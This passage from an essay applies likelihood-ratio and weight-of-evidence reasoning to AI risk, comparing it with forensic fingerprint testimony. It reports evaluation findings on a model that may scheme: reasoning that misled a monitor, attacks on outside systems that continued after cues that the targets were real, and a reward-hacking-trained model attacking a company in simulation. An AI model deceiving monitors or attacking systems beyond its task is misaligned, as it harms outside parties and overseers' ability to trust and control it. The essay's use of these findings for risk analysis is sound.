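The 0.3 is the most doubtful number in the table, because a skilled schemer might leave nothing to find. If investigators would find no concealment 90% of the time even if the model were scheming, their finding would not count against scheming at all. There were also slight signs of suppression. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question described them as private, compared with 13% otherwise. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which flagged about 1% of its actions when the reasoning was included and about 50% once researchers removed it. Either biased reasoning or deliberate deception of overseers could have produced this result, so it does little to distinguish "reckless" from "scheming".

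Some of Anthropic's experiments distinguished between narrower hypotheses. After its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. If so, signs that the systems were real should have made attacks rarer. Researchers added such signs and reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to the upload. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted against outside systems in about 45% of runs. This result is much more probable if the model was indifferent to whether the systems were real than if it had honestly mistaken them for simulations.

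But when the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, which the hypothesis of complete indifference doesn't predict. Turing warned that there may be "other theories not yet suggested", and the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses can be large even when both are wrong.

### Overlapping and missing evidence

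Turing's total for the dead man assumes that the three facts are independent, both among men who die of heart failure and among men who don't. Good, in *Weight of Evidence* (1985), emphasises that simple addition requires independence under both hypotheses. Otherwise, each new piece of evidence counts only for what it adds to the earlier ones:

W(e and f) = W(e) + W(f, given e).

Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs. One outside partner had built all the exercises, and four of the runs repeated a single exercise, with the model attacking the same target each time. If each run multiplied the odds of "reckless" against "careful" by five, all seven together would multiply them by about 78,000. If the first run multiplied the odds by five and each later run by only 1.2, the total would be about 15.

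Likelihood ratios for catastrophe can fail to multiply even when the findings are independent given whether alignment is hard or easy. Suppose a second finding is just like e and independent of it in this sense. The two ratios for "hard" multiply to 9. With a 50% prior for "hard", the combined ratio for catastrophe is 2.2, less than the 2.8 obtained by multiplying 1.67 by 1.67. Even certainty that alignment is hard would raise p(doom) only from 27.5% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.6.

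Selective reporting is harder to detect. One aid is Turing's theorem that the average ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1. The laboratory test flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, so a flag has a ratio of 8 for "dangerous" and a pass has a ratio of 2/9. For a safe system, the average is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2/9 = 1. If ten independent runs produce one flag and nine passes, reporting only the flag gives a ratio of 8 for danger, while the full results favour safety by about 95,000 to 1.

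Laboratories could therefore announce the ratio for every possible result before running a test, and then publish all the results. When they search old records, they can at least publish the size of the search. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, then about 481 million, and found no other case as severe as the four. But most of those transcripts may have offered a model no opportunity to break into anything, so readers would also need to know how many did offer one.

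### Whose ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, object that a likelihood ratio is a personal judgement too. Under Bayes' rule, a juror multiplies her prior odds by her own ratio, and decision theory gives her no grounds for substituting the expert's. The expert's number depends on the alternative scenarios he considered and the statistical model he chose. In their example with simulated fingerprints, the highest similarity score among 100,000 pairs from different fingers was 36. For a score of 37, models that fitted the data acceptably gave ratios with no upper limit. Lund and Iyer want experts to state what counts as an acceptable model and to publish the whole range of ratios those models produce.

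Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, call this a straw man. They agree that the court must form its own ratio, and say that nobody has recommended otherwise. The expert explains how she reached her number and faces cross-examination, and the jury may accept, reject or modify the number. They also think an expert who gives no ratio still has to compare how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and that a ratio makes this comparison explicit.

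Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, cite publications that seem to encourage people to adopt the expert's ratio. They also calculate how far a juror might discount it. Their juror, Alice, thinks an examiner has some skill but is unsure how much. When he says two fingerprints match, she gives his statement a ratio of 4. After seeing the results of about 10,000 test comparisons, she raises this to 358. In another example, an expert with no test record reports a ratio of a billion, and Alice gives his report a ratio of about 2.

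Gittelson and colleagues are right that a personal ratio can still be useful if its author has to defend it. But cross-examination is a poor substitute for a record of tested judgments, and nobody can have such a record for evidence about AI catastrophes. This is another reason to prefer narrow hypotheses, because researchers can build models with known faults and observe what they do. Anthropic trained one version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tasks. In a simulation, that version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary models never did. Such an attack by an unfamiliar model is evidence that it had similar training. But because no ordinary model attacked, these data, like the fingerprint scores, set no upper limit on the ratio.

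Keynes and Williamson would deny that likelihood ratios are merely personal, since they hold that P(e | h) can have a correct value. This is most convincing when the hypothesis itself specifies the value. In Good's example, a loaded die lands on six a third of the time, so each six has a ratio of 2 for "loaded" against "fair", and a personalist will agree. The hypothesis "the model is scheming" doesn't specify how often the model will leave traces, so investigators have to judge that themselves.

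### When someone needs a posterior

A court has reasons to keep experts from giving a prior, because the jury has heard other evidence and must decide the verdict. Governments have no such reason when they ask about AI, and an expert may have a better-informed prior than the official she advises. The expert should therefore report her likelihood ratios, her prior and her posterior separately. The official can then use the expert's prior if he has none, or substitute his own and still use the ratios.

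She may not need an exact prior. In the earlier example, a laboratory would lose five times as much by releasing a dangerous system as it would gain by releasing a safe one, so it should hold the system back if the odds of danger are above 1 to 5. A flag multiplies the odds by 8, so the laboratory should hold back a flagged system if the prior odds were above 1 to 40, a probability of about 2.4%. Officials who began at 5% and at 50% would both hold the system back, and would need to argue about priors only with someone who began below 2.4%.

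Decisions about catastrophe also require judging how dangerous each narrower hypothesis is, and the prior usually matters more in these decisions. Turing's three messages multiplied his odds by 300 million, while the findings about Claude multiplied Ann's by 2.5. If her prior of 2% had been ten times too high, she would have ended up at about 0.5% instead of 4.9%.
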